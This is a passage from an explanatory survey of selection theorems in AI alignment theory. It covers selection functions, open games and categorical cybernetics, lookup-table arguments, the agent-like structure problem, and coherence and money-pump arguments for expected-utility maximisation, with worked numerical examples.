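This type is so wide that it also includes constant functions, which return the same option whatever p is, as a rock does. These functions are necessary in Escardó and Oliva's theory because they represent moves that are already fixed. If the second player in the two-move game always plays d, we can replace the minimiser with the constant function for d. The maximiser then compares 1 with 4 and plays b, and the product returns (b, d).

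Requiring a goal as well as the type does not help if any quantifier counts as a goal, since every selection function attains one. A rock's goal would be to bring about whatever results from lying still. A constant function can attain even a reasonable-sounding goal. In one example, Hedges and colleagues model satisficing as accepting any outcome within a fixed distance of the outcome of some ideal option, and they note that a constant function attains this goal by always choosing the ideal option. By contrast, a constant function can fail the goal of the satisficer with a fixed threshold of 10, for instance by sticking to a usual option that yields 5 when another yields 12.

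Requiring that the choice vary with the model is also not enough. The driver choosing between the bridge and the tunnel has two choices under each of four models, which makes 2⁴ = 16 selection functions. Four of them choose the faster route whenever the routes differ, and four choose the slower one. The other eight take the same route in both models where the routes differ. Two of these eight are constant, and six vary with the model. One of the six takes the tunnel when both routes are slow and the bridge otherwise, so its choice changes only where it makes no difference to the travel time.

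A theorem therefore needs a condition on *how* the choice varies, and low regret across suitable environments is one such condition. Suppose a driver scores 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, and selection keeps only drivers whose regret is below 1 both when only the bridge is fast and when only the tunnel is fast. Any such driver who does not choose at random must take the bridge in the first case and the tunnel in the second, which leaves only four of the sixteen functions. This is a very small selection theorem, and it needs both environments, because a driver who always takes the bridge has zero regret in the first. The same difficulty arises in theorems about controllers, because one fixed setting is sometimes the best possible control.

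The small theorem also assumes that the driver has a correct model. A real system receives observations, and a theorem about it would have to show that the system turns them into something like p. A comment on *(A → B) → A* points out that a chooser also needs some information about its options or outcomes, such as a way to compare outcomes. If a program has no information about them except the name of one option, the only selection function it can implement is the constant one that returns that option.

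Even a perfect maximiser's behaviour depends on what p means. Nardo considers a prisoner's dilemma between two exact replicas. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes, so p holds the other player's choice fixed. Defecting then yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player chooses. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what it is evidence for, and a replica's choice is evidence that the other will choose the same, so p assigns 3 to cooperating and 1 to defecting. An agent that maximises p therefore defects under the causal reading and cooperates under the evidential one, and the type (X → R) → X is compatible with both.

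### Uncertainty and AI agents

So far each option has led to one known outcome. The simplest way to add uncertainty is to replace R by ΔR, the set of probability distributions over outcomes. The type becomes (X → ΔR) → X, and p now gives the probability of each outcome for each option. An expected-utility maximiser has this type. Its utility function is part of the particular selection function, so it does not appear in the type.

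Another possibility is Δ(X → R) → X, where the agent takes a probability distribution over complete models. The difference matters if the agent cares about what it missed. Suppose an agent may open one of two boxes. In the first version, a single coin toss decides which box contains the only prize. In the second, a separate toss for each box decides whether it contains a prize. Each box has a prize with probability one half in both versions, so an agent of type (X → ΔR) → X cannot distinguish them. But the chance of opening an empty box while the other contains a prize is one half in the first version and one quarter in the second, so an agent that strongly dislikes that mistake might prefer the second.

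Neither type covers where the probabilities come from. A fuller design gives the agent two selection functions. The first takes a rule that scores forecasts against the observations so far and returns the forecast with the best score. The second takes that forecast and returns an action. The agent then observes the result, updates the scores and repeats. Unlike the single type, this design separates what the agent believes from what it wants. However, the product ⊗ cannot combine the two functions, because it requires them to share a set of outcomes, and here the outcomes are accuracy scores for the first and events in the world for the second.

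Uncertainty about other players has received more mathematical attention. *Monad Transformers for Backtracking Search* (Hedges, 2014) extends selection functions so that they can be combined with other program features, including nondeterminism, and obtains a form of backward induction for some nondeterministic games. Oliva's 2021 talk on the same construction, *The Selection Monad Transformer*, uses noughts and crosses to show why it is needed. Every first move is optimal against a perfect opponent, because perfect play always ends in a draw, but some first moves are better than others against an opponent who makes mistakes.

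Suppose the payoff for (a, c) in the two-move game is 30 instead of 3. Against a perfect minimiser, the maximiser should still play b, because a would still lead to a payoff of 1. But if the minimiser picks the wrong reply with probability q, the expected payoff is 1 + 29q for a and 2 + 2q for b, so a is better whenever q is above 1/27, or about 4%. Ordinary backward induction selects b whatever the value of q.

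Some programmers have used selection functions to build AI systems. *Finding optimal strategies in sequential games with the novel selection monad* (2021) models each choice of move in a game-playing program as a selection function and combines a list of these functions to find a perfect play. This requires trying every possibility, which is infeasible for most real problems. *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)* (2025) makes the same criticism of earlier programming languages with built-in choice, which assume that every option is known and the best one is always picked. That assumption is unreasonable for learning algorithms. The paper's alternative lets programmers supply their own strategies for choosing, so a program can use selection functions without optimising perfectly.

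In both cases a person writes the selection function into the program. A selection theorem would have to show that training produces one. The breadth of the type makes this harder to show, because the training process has that type whether or not the trained network does. Garrabrant observed that gradient descent looks roughly like a function of type (A → B) → A, since it takes in how the loss responds to small changes in a network's parameters and returns a change to make.

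## Agents as parts with feedback: open games and categorical cybernetics

A bare selection function takes in the outcome of every option. It has no input for observations, no memory and no channel through which results come back. The product ⊗ joins players in sequence, but only if they share a set of outcomes. To model a firm whose departments observe different things and pass results to one another, we need parts with interfaces that specify what each part takes in and sends out on every side.

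*Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) provided such interfaces for games. Its "open game" is a piece of a game that other pieces can attach to. Later work, called categorical cybernetics, extended the idea to neural networks and reinforcement learning. Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback, and category theory is a branch of mathematics about how things compose.

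### One map forward, one map back

The basic connector is a lens. A lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) is a pair of functions:

forward: X → Y

backward: X × R → S

The forward function turns an input x into an output y, which goes to the rest of the world. The world returns a value r, and the backward function combines r with x to produce feedback s for whatever supplied x.

Lenses can compute derivatives, for example. A squaring lens sends x forward to x² and sends r back as 2x × r. A tripling lens sends y forward to 3y and sends r back as 3r. If we join them end to end and start at x = 5, the squaring lens produces 25 and the tripling lens produces 75. If we then send 1 back, the tripling lens returns 3 and the squaring lens returns 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, which is the derivative of 3x² at 5. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute how a network's loss depends on its parameters, does the same thing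 across many layers.

### The four components of an open game

An open game from (X, S) to (Y, R) takes observations from X and outputs moves in Y. R contains the feedback the players receive on their moves, and S contains the feedback the game sends to whatever came before it.

The first component is a set Σ of strategies. For one player who sees x and picks y, a strategy is a function from X to Y. For several players, each element of Σ lists one strategy per player.

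Next, the play function runs a strategy on an observation and returns a move:

P : Σ × X → Y

The coplay function computes the feedback for earlier players:

C : Σ × X × R → S

Ghani and colleagues explain coplay with the example of a worker who gets a bonus and gives a friend money to buy champagne. The friend's play function turns the money into a purchase, and the coplay function turns the result of the purchase into something for the worker.

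The last component is the best-response relation. It depends on a context (x, k), where x is what has already happened and the function k gives the result of each possible move:

B : X × (Y → R) → relations on Σ

The best-response relation links σ to σ′ if every player's part of σ′ is a good choice when everyone else follows σ. An equilibrium is a strategy list that is a best response to itself. For a single player, σ′ is a best response if σ′(x) is in argmax k, or in the set given by another selection function.

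When game G comes before game H, the players in G need to know what their moves will bring them. If H's players follow τ, the answer is

k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y)))

Suppose the worker can hand over $20 or $50, and bottles at those prices are worth $30 and $55 to the worker. If the friend spends all the money and coplay returns the bottle's value minus the money handed over, then k′(20) = 10 and k′(50) = 5, so the worker should hand over $20. If the friend changes habits or uses a different shop, k′ changes but the worker's decision rule stays the same.

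Hedges noted in *Morphisms of open games* (2017) that writing a model as an open game builds in one standard of success, the Nash equilibrium without randomised strategies. In games with several stages, this standard is known to allow threats that would hurt whoever carried them out. Suppose a new firm can enter a market or stay out. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives each firm 1, or start a price war, which costs each firm 1. "Stay out" together with "fight any entrant" is an equilibrium, although fighting would hurt the incumbent, because the best-response condition checks the incumbent's strategy only at the observation that actually occurs, which here is that the new firm stays out. Backward induction would reject the threat. Selection by results would miss it too, because if no rival ever enters, an incumbent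 that would fight earns the same profits as one that would share.

The original definition also left out chance. *Bayesian open games* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2019) extended the definition to random environments, random choices and players with incomplete information.

### A prisoner's dilemma from two parts

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate (C, C) and 1 if both defect (D, D). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player is an open game with nothing to observe, so a strategy is just a move.

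Parallel composition pairs the two strategies and gives each player a separate context, in which the other player's strategy σ stays fixed:

k₁(y₁) = player 1's payoff at (y₁, σ₂)

k₂(y₂) = player 2's payoff at (σ₁, y₂)

| Current strategies | Player 1's payoff from C or D | Player 2's payoff from C or D | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 3 or 5 | 3 or 5 | (D, D) |
| (C, D) | 0 or 1 | 3 or 5 | (D, D) |
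| (D, C) | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 | (D, D) |
| (D, D) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | (D, D) |

Every row leads to mutual defection, so (D, D) is the only pair that is a best response to itself. The calculation used only the two players' decision rules and the payoffs.

The finished game does not record how many players it has. Ghani and colleagues treat two open games as equal if some one-to-one matching of their strategies preserves everything else. By that definition, this prisoner's dilemma equals a game in which one player picks the largest of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, because both have four strategies, one of which is always the best response. They call this a technical consequence of their definition, and a more elaborate construction keeps the two games distinct. Still, the same problem is likely to arise when trying to count the agents in a system from its strategies and equilibria alone.

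### Parameters, interfaces and selection

*Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) identified the lack of players as a weakness of open games. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) remedied this by separating the agent from the situation in which it acts.

Categorical cybernetics starts with parametrised maps. A parametrised map from X to Y with parameter set Ω is a function Ω × X → Y, where the parameter and the input come from different sources. A neural network is an example, with its weights as the parameter. Composing two parametrised maps gives a map that keeps both parameters. A parametrised lens also has a backward function, which produces feedback for both the parameter and the input.

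An optic is a more general kind of lens whose forward part can store private data for its backward part to use. (In a lens, this data is a copy of the input.) Capucci and colleagues interpret the private data as an agent's memory, which links feedback to the action that led to it.

In their diagrams, the situation runs horizontally and the agents attach from above, through the parameters, so the same situation can be used with different agents. Goals are selection relations, which is another name for permissive selection functions. With the payoffs above, two separate maximisers defect and get 1 each. A single player who controls both moves and maximises the total chooses among outcomes worth 6, 5, 5 and 2, and so cooperates on both moves.

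Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, fit the same scheme. A generator produces fake images, and a discriminator gives each image a score, which should be low for real images and high for fakes. Gradient descent adjusts the generator to lower the scores of its fakes, while gradient ascent adjusts the discriminator to raise them. The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once for fakes and once for real images, but the two boxes are a single player because the same weights are copied to both.

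An agent's parts are then distributed as follows.

| | Player in a game | Neural network in training | Q-learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Strategy | Weights | Table of estimated values |
| Forward interface | Observations in, moves out | Inputs in, predictions out | States in, actions out |
| Feedback | Payoffs | Derivatives of the loss | Rewards and next states |
| What sets the parameter | Selection relation, such as argmax | Gradient descent | Update rule for the table |

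### What the feedback has to contain

Capucci (2023), in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, pointed out that the earlier "open games with agency" had no agents by his own group's definition. That definition required an agent to be a working component attached to the parameters, as gradient descent is for a network. In the games, the preferences were only a condition that the modeller applied from outside to pick out the equilibria.

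Capucci models players as components he calls selection lenses. Each takes in feedback and returns the set of strategies the player might switch to. The feedback must be a whole payoff function, because a player who learns only that its payoff was 1 cannot tell whether another move would have earned a higher payoff. When whole payoff functions are passed backwards, the play function determines the coplay function, and the Nash equilibria are exactly the strategy lists that the system of players may return unchanged.

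The players compete because of how the feedback is divided. Suppose both defect. Player 1 receives the payoffs for (C, D) and (D, D), and player 2 receives those for (D, C) and (D, D). Neither receives the payoffs for (C, C), where both would be better off. A coalition of the two would receive the payoffs for all four outcomes. Capucci notes that there is a standard way to break up a coalition but no standard way to form one, because the members would have to agree on how to share the payoffs.

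Gradients, by contrast, can be split between parameters without losing information. If a loss depends on two parameters, its gradient is the pair of partial derivatives, and each parameter receives one. Capucci attributes the peculiar behaviour of competitive games to this difference.

He also suggests sending back each payoff's difference from the current payoff, instead of the payoff itself. When both players cooperate, each would then learn that defecting gains 2. Game theorists call these differences regret. The largest one matches the earlier definition, with the other players' strategies held fixed.

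### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent has to discover the payoffs by acting. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) describes several of the main algorithms with one lens. The lens's forward function turns the agent's parameters into a policy, and its backward function turns experience into a target for changing the parameters. An update rule applies the change, the environment responds to the new policy, and the loop repeats.

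Two algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning, differ only in the target. Both keep a table Q(s, a) that estimates the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. Suppose the current estimate is 2. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state where "left" has an estimated value of 4 and "right" 10. It then goes left in order to explore. With future rewards discounted by 0.9, the targets are

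SARSA: 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

Q-learning: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

If the update rule moves the estimate halfway to the target, SARSA's new estimate is 3.3 and Q-learning's is 6. They differ because SARSA's target uses the action the agent took, while Q-learning's uses the action with the highest value in the table. In the diagram, Q-learning therefore has a second, internal policy that never acts on the environment.

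Dynamic programming, which assumes a perfect model of the environment, alternates between improving its value estimates and improving its policy. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto show that only the first step comes from an optic. Improving a value estimate requires only the expected value of what follows under the current policy, but improving the policy, the step that more closely resembles making a choice, requires comparing all the actions.

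### Whether selection produces this form

A selection theorem for this formalism would have to prove that systems which perform well in some class of environments contain parameters, feedback channels and a rule that sets the parameters. The works described here all assume this structure and show how much it can describe, but none proves such a theorem.

The definition by itself excludes almost nothing, since Ghani and colleagues place "no conditions whatsoever" on the four components. A rock is an open game with one strategy, which is always in equilibrium. Ghani and colleagues suggest calling such games "zero-player". The modeller also chooses what counts as a parameter and what counts as an input. For example, a thermostat's rule, "heat if the temperature is below the setting", is a function of two numbers, and either could be the parameter. Capucci and colleagues accept this, remarking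 in a footnote that agency is a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself.

Recent work has extended the formalism without changing this. In *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics*, Spivak (2026) derives the step-by-step behaviour of a whole system, including gradient descent with backpropagation, from a parameter space, a lens and a "potential", which is a loss in machine learning and an energy in physics. But the modeller must supply the potential and choose what the system stores. In a row of particles joined by springs, for example, a disturbance spreads out like heat if the state contains only the particles' positions, but travels as a wave if it also contains their momentum. The wiring and the potential are the same in both cases, so a theorem that established only those would not determine the system's behaviour.

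*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses related mathematics to compare software agents with networks of genes that regulate one another. It describes an agent's capability by its interface instead of its weights. This description makes very different systems comparable, but gives no reason to expect training to produce a particular interface.

Selected systems are rarely optimal, so a theorem would also need a version of the formalism that tolerates error. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) provides one. A choice counts as ε-approximate if it would be fully acceptable after changing each payoff by at most ε. In the prisoner's dilemma above, one player cooperating while the other defects becomes an approximate equilibrium at ε = 0.5, and mutual cooperation does at ε = 1. Ghani proves that when players move simultaneously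 and each has finitely many options, the approximate equilibria of the whole game are exactly those built from the approximate choices of its parts. For games played in sequence, he proves only one of the two inclusions needed for this equality. These results are useful for working out how errors combine, but they assume that the system has these parts, which a selection theorem would have to prove.

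The formalism may be better suited to stating a selection theorem's premises. In Capucci's diagram of machine learning, gradient descent is the component that deserves the name "learner", and the network is the situation in which it acts. The diagram thus shows both training and the trained system, with an exact boundary between them. Freezing the weights removes gradient descent, and the diagram does not determine whether anything inside the network has come to play a similar role. Proving that something has would require a premise about performance, such as low regret across many environments. The regulator theorem for embodied agents, which Capucci co-wrote, starts from successful performance, but its conclusion concerns the beliefs an observer can attribute to a system, not the parts the system contains.

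## Behaving like an agent and being built like one

An observer may be able to attribute beliefs to a system that has no part for holding them, so selection theorems make claims of three strengths. A *behavioural* claim is that a system acts as if it had some structure, such as a world model. A *recoverability* claim is that someone could compute the content of that structure from the system's whole policy. A *structural* claim is that the structure is an identifiable part of the system's internal mechanism.

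A simple machine whose job is to light a lamp can show how the three differ. A red button lights the lamp two times in three, a blue button lights it half the time, and the machine always presses red. It acts as if it had estimated both chances and picked the higher one, so the behavioural claim is true. But "always press red" would still be the best policy if the red button worked nine times in ten, so nobody could work out the two-thirds figure from the policy.

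In another version of the task, a wheel replaces the blue button. Before each turn, a dial shows the wheel's chance of lighting the lamp as a whole percentage from 0 to 100. A machine that does this task perfectly presses red at readings up to 66% and spins the wheel from 67% upwards. Anyone who tests the machine at every reading can therefore learn that the red button works between 66% and 67% of the time, so the recoverability claim is true as well.

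An engineer could build this machine with a memory cell that holds the number 2/3 and a circuit that compares it with the dial, or with a list that gives an action for each of the 101 dial readings. The two versions behave identically, so telling them apart requires opening them up. The structural claim is true only of the version with the memory cell. Changing its stored number to one half changes the machine's choice at every reading from 51% to 66%, while changing one row of the list changes only one choice.

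The coherence theorems are claims about behaviour. Some recent theorems on world models go further and establish recoverability. Cifuentes (2026) computes an environment's transition probabilities from how a competent agent acts when given various goals (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*). For the goals in that proof, an agent can be optimal even if it moves at random after its first step, so it need not use those probabilities to navigate.

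### The lookup-table argument

A short argument shows that good behaviour alone cannot guarantee agent-like parts.

1. By definition, a policy's response depends only on the history of observations.
2. If there are finitely many possible observations and the agent acts for a limited time, there are finitely many histories.
3. A table can therefore list every history with the policy's response beside it.
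4. A device that looks up the current history and gives the listed response has the same policy, so it has the same regret in every environment.
5. Each row is independent of the others, so no part of the table models the world, holds a goal or searches for a plan.

It follows that no standard of performance can guarantee such parts, however high the standard and however varied the environments.

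In 2019 Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He did not accept the table as a counterexample, because perhaps the only way to obtain such a table is to have something agent-like search for it. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to someone's attention. The last option covers a program that prints every possible table, because something must still search the output for the good one.

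A commenter asked about the *Sphex* wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. The wasp does not search, but evolution arguably did, and Garrabrant was inclined to count evolution as agent-like. Counting evolution keeps the wasp from refuting the conjecture, but it makes the conjecture much less informative about trained networks. Every trained network has a training process and a team of engineers in its history, so the conjecture could be true whatever the network itself contained.

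A more useful objection to the lookup table is its size. An agent that receives 100 binary observations can have 2^100 different histories, so its table needs about 1.27 × 10^30 entries. Even at one bit per entry, a network with a trillion 16-bit parameters could only store a table for little more than 40 observations. If a network of that size acts well across 100 observations, in environments that call for many different responses, it must be using patterns that make the full table unnecessary. A bound on description length therefore rules out the table, but it is again an open question whether the remaining candidates are agent-like.

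Limited memory also restricts the candidates. In *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, Vardhan considers agents with a fixed number of internal states. Two histories are equivalent if the policy responds identically to anything that might follow them. An agent with finite memory can implement a policy only if the policy sorts all histories into finitely many groups of equivalent histories. For example, an agent that presses a button whenever the number of 1s so far is odd needs only two internal states, however long it runs. If the environment records the agent's actions and shows them to it later, the agent can use the environment as external memory and do things that its internal states alone would not allow.

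The odd-number policy also shows that meeting a size limit is little evidence that a policy is an agent. It replaces a table of 10^30 entries with two states, yet nobody would call it an agent.

### Wentworth's version of the problem

After Thomas Kwa offered a $5,000 prize for a solution to the agent-like structure problem, Wentworth explained what he would accept as one in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). A solution would have to show that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. That probability should approach 1 as the system grows or the selection becomes stronger.

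Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a part that accepts a wide range of problems and returns a plan for solving each. It need not work by listing every possible action. The world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Each must exchange information with everything else only through its own interface to count as a separate part. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in the world model does not violate this condition, because it carries no information about anything outside. Results that establish only equivalent behaviour, including the coherence theorems, do not qualify.

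Thane Ruthenis, a commenter, argued informally for the conjecture. To control a distant point, a system has to predict and offset everything else that affects that point, and any internal process that allows this is a world model by definition. The system will also face new disturbances, so it needs some general method for extracting solutions from its model. The weak step is calling any such process a world model by definition, because the list of 101 dial readings accounts perfectly for how reliable the red button is, but no part of the list is a model of the button.

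Another commenter, Alex Flint, looked for systems that have distant effects without planning. One was a computer programmed to wait a day and then take over other machines through a security flaw. Adam Jermyn answered that this works only until someone fixes the flaw, whereas a system that could plan would look for another. The word "robustly" in the premise is meant to exclude such cases.

Flint's more serious challenge was an agent that models and plans but has no separate part for either. It starts with some plan and samples several possible world models, scoring each by how well it fits the observations. For each model, it adjusts the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it under that model, with larger adjustments for models with better scores. It then repeats this with new samples. The agent never stores its overall beliefs in memory, but Flint expects it to reach the same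 plan as an agent that settles its beliefs before planning, though with more computation.

If Flint is right, good performance cannot guarantee that an agent has separate parts for modelling and planning, even when it does both. Flint suggested proving instead that the most computationally *efficient* agents keep the two apart, and gave an example in which efficiency has this effect. A central computer sends out simple robots every day and makes more of whichever kinds did best. To speed up this slow process, an engineer could train a predictor of how each robot design would perform, then search for designs with good predictions. The faster system has a clear world model and search process, both of which are hard to locate in the original.

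Wentworth would accept a proof in any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to show that the conjecture fails in every such framework. He would not be persuaded by a disproof in which the environment can be any program, because the real world has helpful regularities, such as a limit on how fast signals travel. This standard is reasonable for choosing what to work on, but it makes the conjecture hard to refute. Wentworth told Flint that a counterexample might only convince him that the problem statement had left out a condition.

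### Altair's formalisation

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tried to give the question a precise mathematical form. An agent, in this post, has a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. The formalisation uses these objects:

- ENV is a class of environments. Each has a hidden state and sends the policy one-bit observations.
- POL is a class of policies, described in a way that specifies their internal design as well as their behaviour.
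- perf(π, t) is the performance of policy π across all of ENV up to time t.
- len(π) is the length of π's description.
- struct(π) is π's degree of agent structure, from 0 to 1. An ideal agent has 1, and a lookup table perhaps 0.

POL(t, δ, n) is then the set of policies that come within δ of ideal performance by time t and have descriptions no longer than n. Altair wants a function ε such that every policy π in this set satisfies

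struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

This is trivially true if ε is always 1. The hope is that, for any fixed n, ε approaches 0 as t grows and δ shrinks. The post's formula has δ going to infinity, which must be a slip, since δ measures a shortfall. The limit n must be at least the length of an ideal agent's description. Otherwise there might be no policy that performs well enough to remain in the set. A developer who knew a network's size, running time and performance could use such a function to calculate its minimum agent structure.

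For fixed n, complete tables are ruled out as t grows, because the number of histories doubles with every observation. Other simple designs may remain possible. For example, if every environment in ENV is a maze without loops, a policy that follows the left-hand wall always gets out, so the environments have to be more varied than that. Altair also allows that some policies with no agent structure might perform perfectly in the limit. He says the statement is not yet a conjecture, because most of its objects have a type but no definition. Struct is probably the hardest to define. It could count the bits needed to turn an ideal agent's program into the policy's program, but an agent like Flint's might then score badly despite doing the same job.

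*Agent structure problem*, from Dovetail, the research group Altair leads, argues that even a negative answer would be useful, because there could then be systems that perform well across many environments without being agents, and these would be less dangerous. But lacking an agent's structure would not by itself make a system less dangerous, since a table that reproduced a dangerous agent's policy would do the same harm. Structure matters more for predicting what a system will do in untested situations, where an agent might form a new plan but a table has no entry.

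### A first structural result

Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) described the group's original results up to then as small. Cross, a later fellow, proved a theorem about internal structure in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026). Cross first concedes that performance in any one finite environment proves nothing about a policy's structure, because some finite table comes arbitrarily close to optimal. The theorem is therefore about a growing series of environments, each adding new states and goals to the one before. A policy's performance is the sum of its chances of success over all starting states and goals, and a policy is more robust if this sum grows faster.

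A finite table must have a default action for inputs it does not list. Once the environment grows beyond the listed inputs, the table returns the default action for every new goal, so it can beat a policy that always takes that action by at most a constant. Any policy that is more robust than every constant-action policy therefore cannot be a finite table.

Cross also assumes the policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. If the policy is not a table, there must be at least two different actions that it gives for infinitely many inputs each. When an input has more symbols than the automaton has states, the automaton must revisit some state, so it must contain loops that lead to each of those two actions. Cross counts two distinct loops, although a single loop that passes through both actions would also meet the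 premises. A similar result holds for automata with a memory stack.

These loops are part of the mechanism, so the conclusion is structural. Cross obtained it by assuming a type of mechanism. Any theorem of this kind has to do so, because a proof that considers only the agent's behavior can't establish what is inside it. But the conclusion is very weak. The two-state policy that counts odd numbers of 1s has the required loop, and Cross accepts that having one is far from enough to make a policy an agent.

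### Why structural conclusions must be probabilistic

Altair's inequality covers every policy that passes the filter, so a single unusual design could disprove it. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, argued that we should expect a selection process to find some ad hoc design that performs well without the structure in question. A structural theorem should therefore claim only that most or nearly all selected systems have the structure. He distinguished three ways to argue for this, each of which could be refuted in a different way.

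| Argument | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Structured designs are easier for the process to find | The process also easily finds many successful designs without the structure |
| Structured designs are the majority of successful designs | A count finds no such majority |
| Structured designs are likelier to come up when sampling successful designs | The real process chooses from a different set, or with different probabilities, and unstructured designs come up more often |

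Wentworth's argument is of the "easier to find" kind. He hopes that selection favours designs that tolerate small changes, and that these designs tend to have separate parts.

The arguments can lead to different conclusions about the lamp machine. Suppose every design is a string of 200 bits. A correct machine with a memory cell uses 60 of them, and a correct list uses 121, including the circuit that reads it. The unused bits can take any value, so there are 2^140 correct machines with a memory cell and 2^79 correct lists. The structured designs outnumber the lists by a factor of about 2 × 10^18, so anyone who sampled correct designs with equal probability would practically never see a list.

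Suppose that training starts with a list of random actions and corrects a row whenever the machine makes a wrong choice. After about 50 corrections the list is perfect, and training has never produced a design with a memory cell. One kind of design does outnumber the other, but a prediction that treats all designs as equally likely is wrong for this process. To apply a count of designs to neural networks, someone would have to show that gradient descent does not favour the less common kind in the same way.

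## Utility functions derived from avoiding dominated choices

The best-known argument that selected systems will have goals starts from waste. It has three steps.

1. Selection removes dominated strategies, because for each of them some alternative does at least as well in every case and better in at least one.
2. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in some situations.
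3. Selected agents will therefore act as if they maximised expected utility.

The conclusion is only about behaviour, so a lookup table could satisfy it. Most of the difficulties are in step 2, which people often describe as a theorem.

### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay 1 coin for the swap. It starts with an apple and 10 coins, and a trader makes three offers.

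| Swap | Fruit held afterwards | Coins left |
|---|---|---|
| Apple for cherry | Cherry | 9 |
| Cherry for banana | Banana | 8 |
| Banana for apple | Apple | 7 |

The agent has paid 3 coins to end up with the apple it started with. Refusing every offer would have left it with the apple and all 10 coins, so its strategy is dominated. No utility function fits these preferences, since it would have to satisfy u(apple) > u(banana) > u(cherry) > u(apple).

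An agent that looks ahead avoids this simple money pump. It sees that taking the second swap would lead to the third, so its choice at that point is between a cherry with 9 coins and an apple with 7. It prefers the cherry and stops there. More careful money pumps arrange the offers so that even an agent that knows them all in advance ends up worse off.

### What the two main theorems assume

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities. It has four axioms.

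- **Completeness:** for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when Z is what it gets otherwise.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

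An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected u. We can work out u from the agent's choices. For example, suppose we set u(apple) = 1 and u(banana) = 0. If the agent is indifferent between an orange and a lottery with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a banana, then u(orange) = 0.7.

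By the complete class theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probabilities that give every possible circumstance a positive chance. For example, a farmer might earn 4 from rice in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, with the reverse for millet. Leasing out the land for 1 in either kind of year is dominated, because choosing a crop by tossing a coin pays 2 on average in both. If the rent rises to 3, leasing is undominated, and it is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance of a wet year between 1/4 and 3/4.

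The theorem derives the farmer's probabilities but assumes the payoffs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead assume probabilities and derive utilities, but their axioms do not mention domination. Neither theorem establishes step 2. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviews the other results that AI safety researchers cite and finds the same gap in each. Dutch book arguments, for example, show that an agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they do not constrain the agent's preferences.

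Money pumps are supposed to show that an agent that violates an axiom can lose out. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022. Thornley points out that these arguments also rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses, and that Gustafsson's pumps for the three axioms other than completeness assume completeness.

### Whether coherence implies a goal

Even if step 2 were a theorem, its conclusion might say very little. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, takes an arbitrary policy and defines a utility function over histories h and actions a:

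U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy earns 1 at every step, and any other policy earns less, so every policy maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches on the floor maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, and the fruit trader maximises one that rewards going in circles. We therefore can't infer from an agent's intelligence alone that it will pursue goals in any ordinary sense. Shah treats the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed agents as a separate argument.

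Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to get morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the program likes talking to the salesperson. But if its internal motives are to save money and get a good membership, the program or its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency, and the repaired version will probably pursue those aims more effectively. Grace doesn't know how strong this force is, and notes that it has not made humans coherent. Her reply also depends on the program having preferences distinct from its behaviour, a structural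 premise that no coherence theorem supplies.

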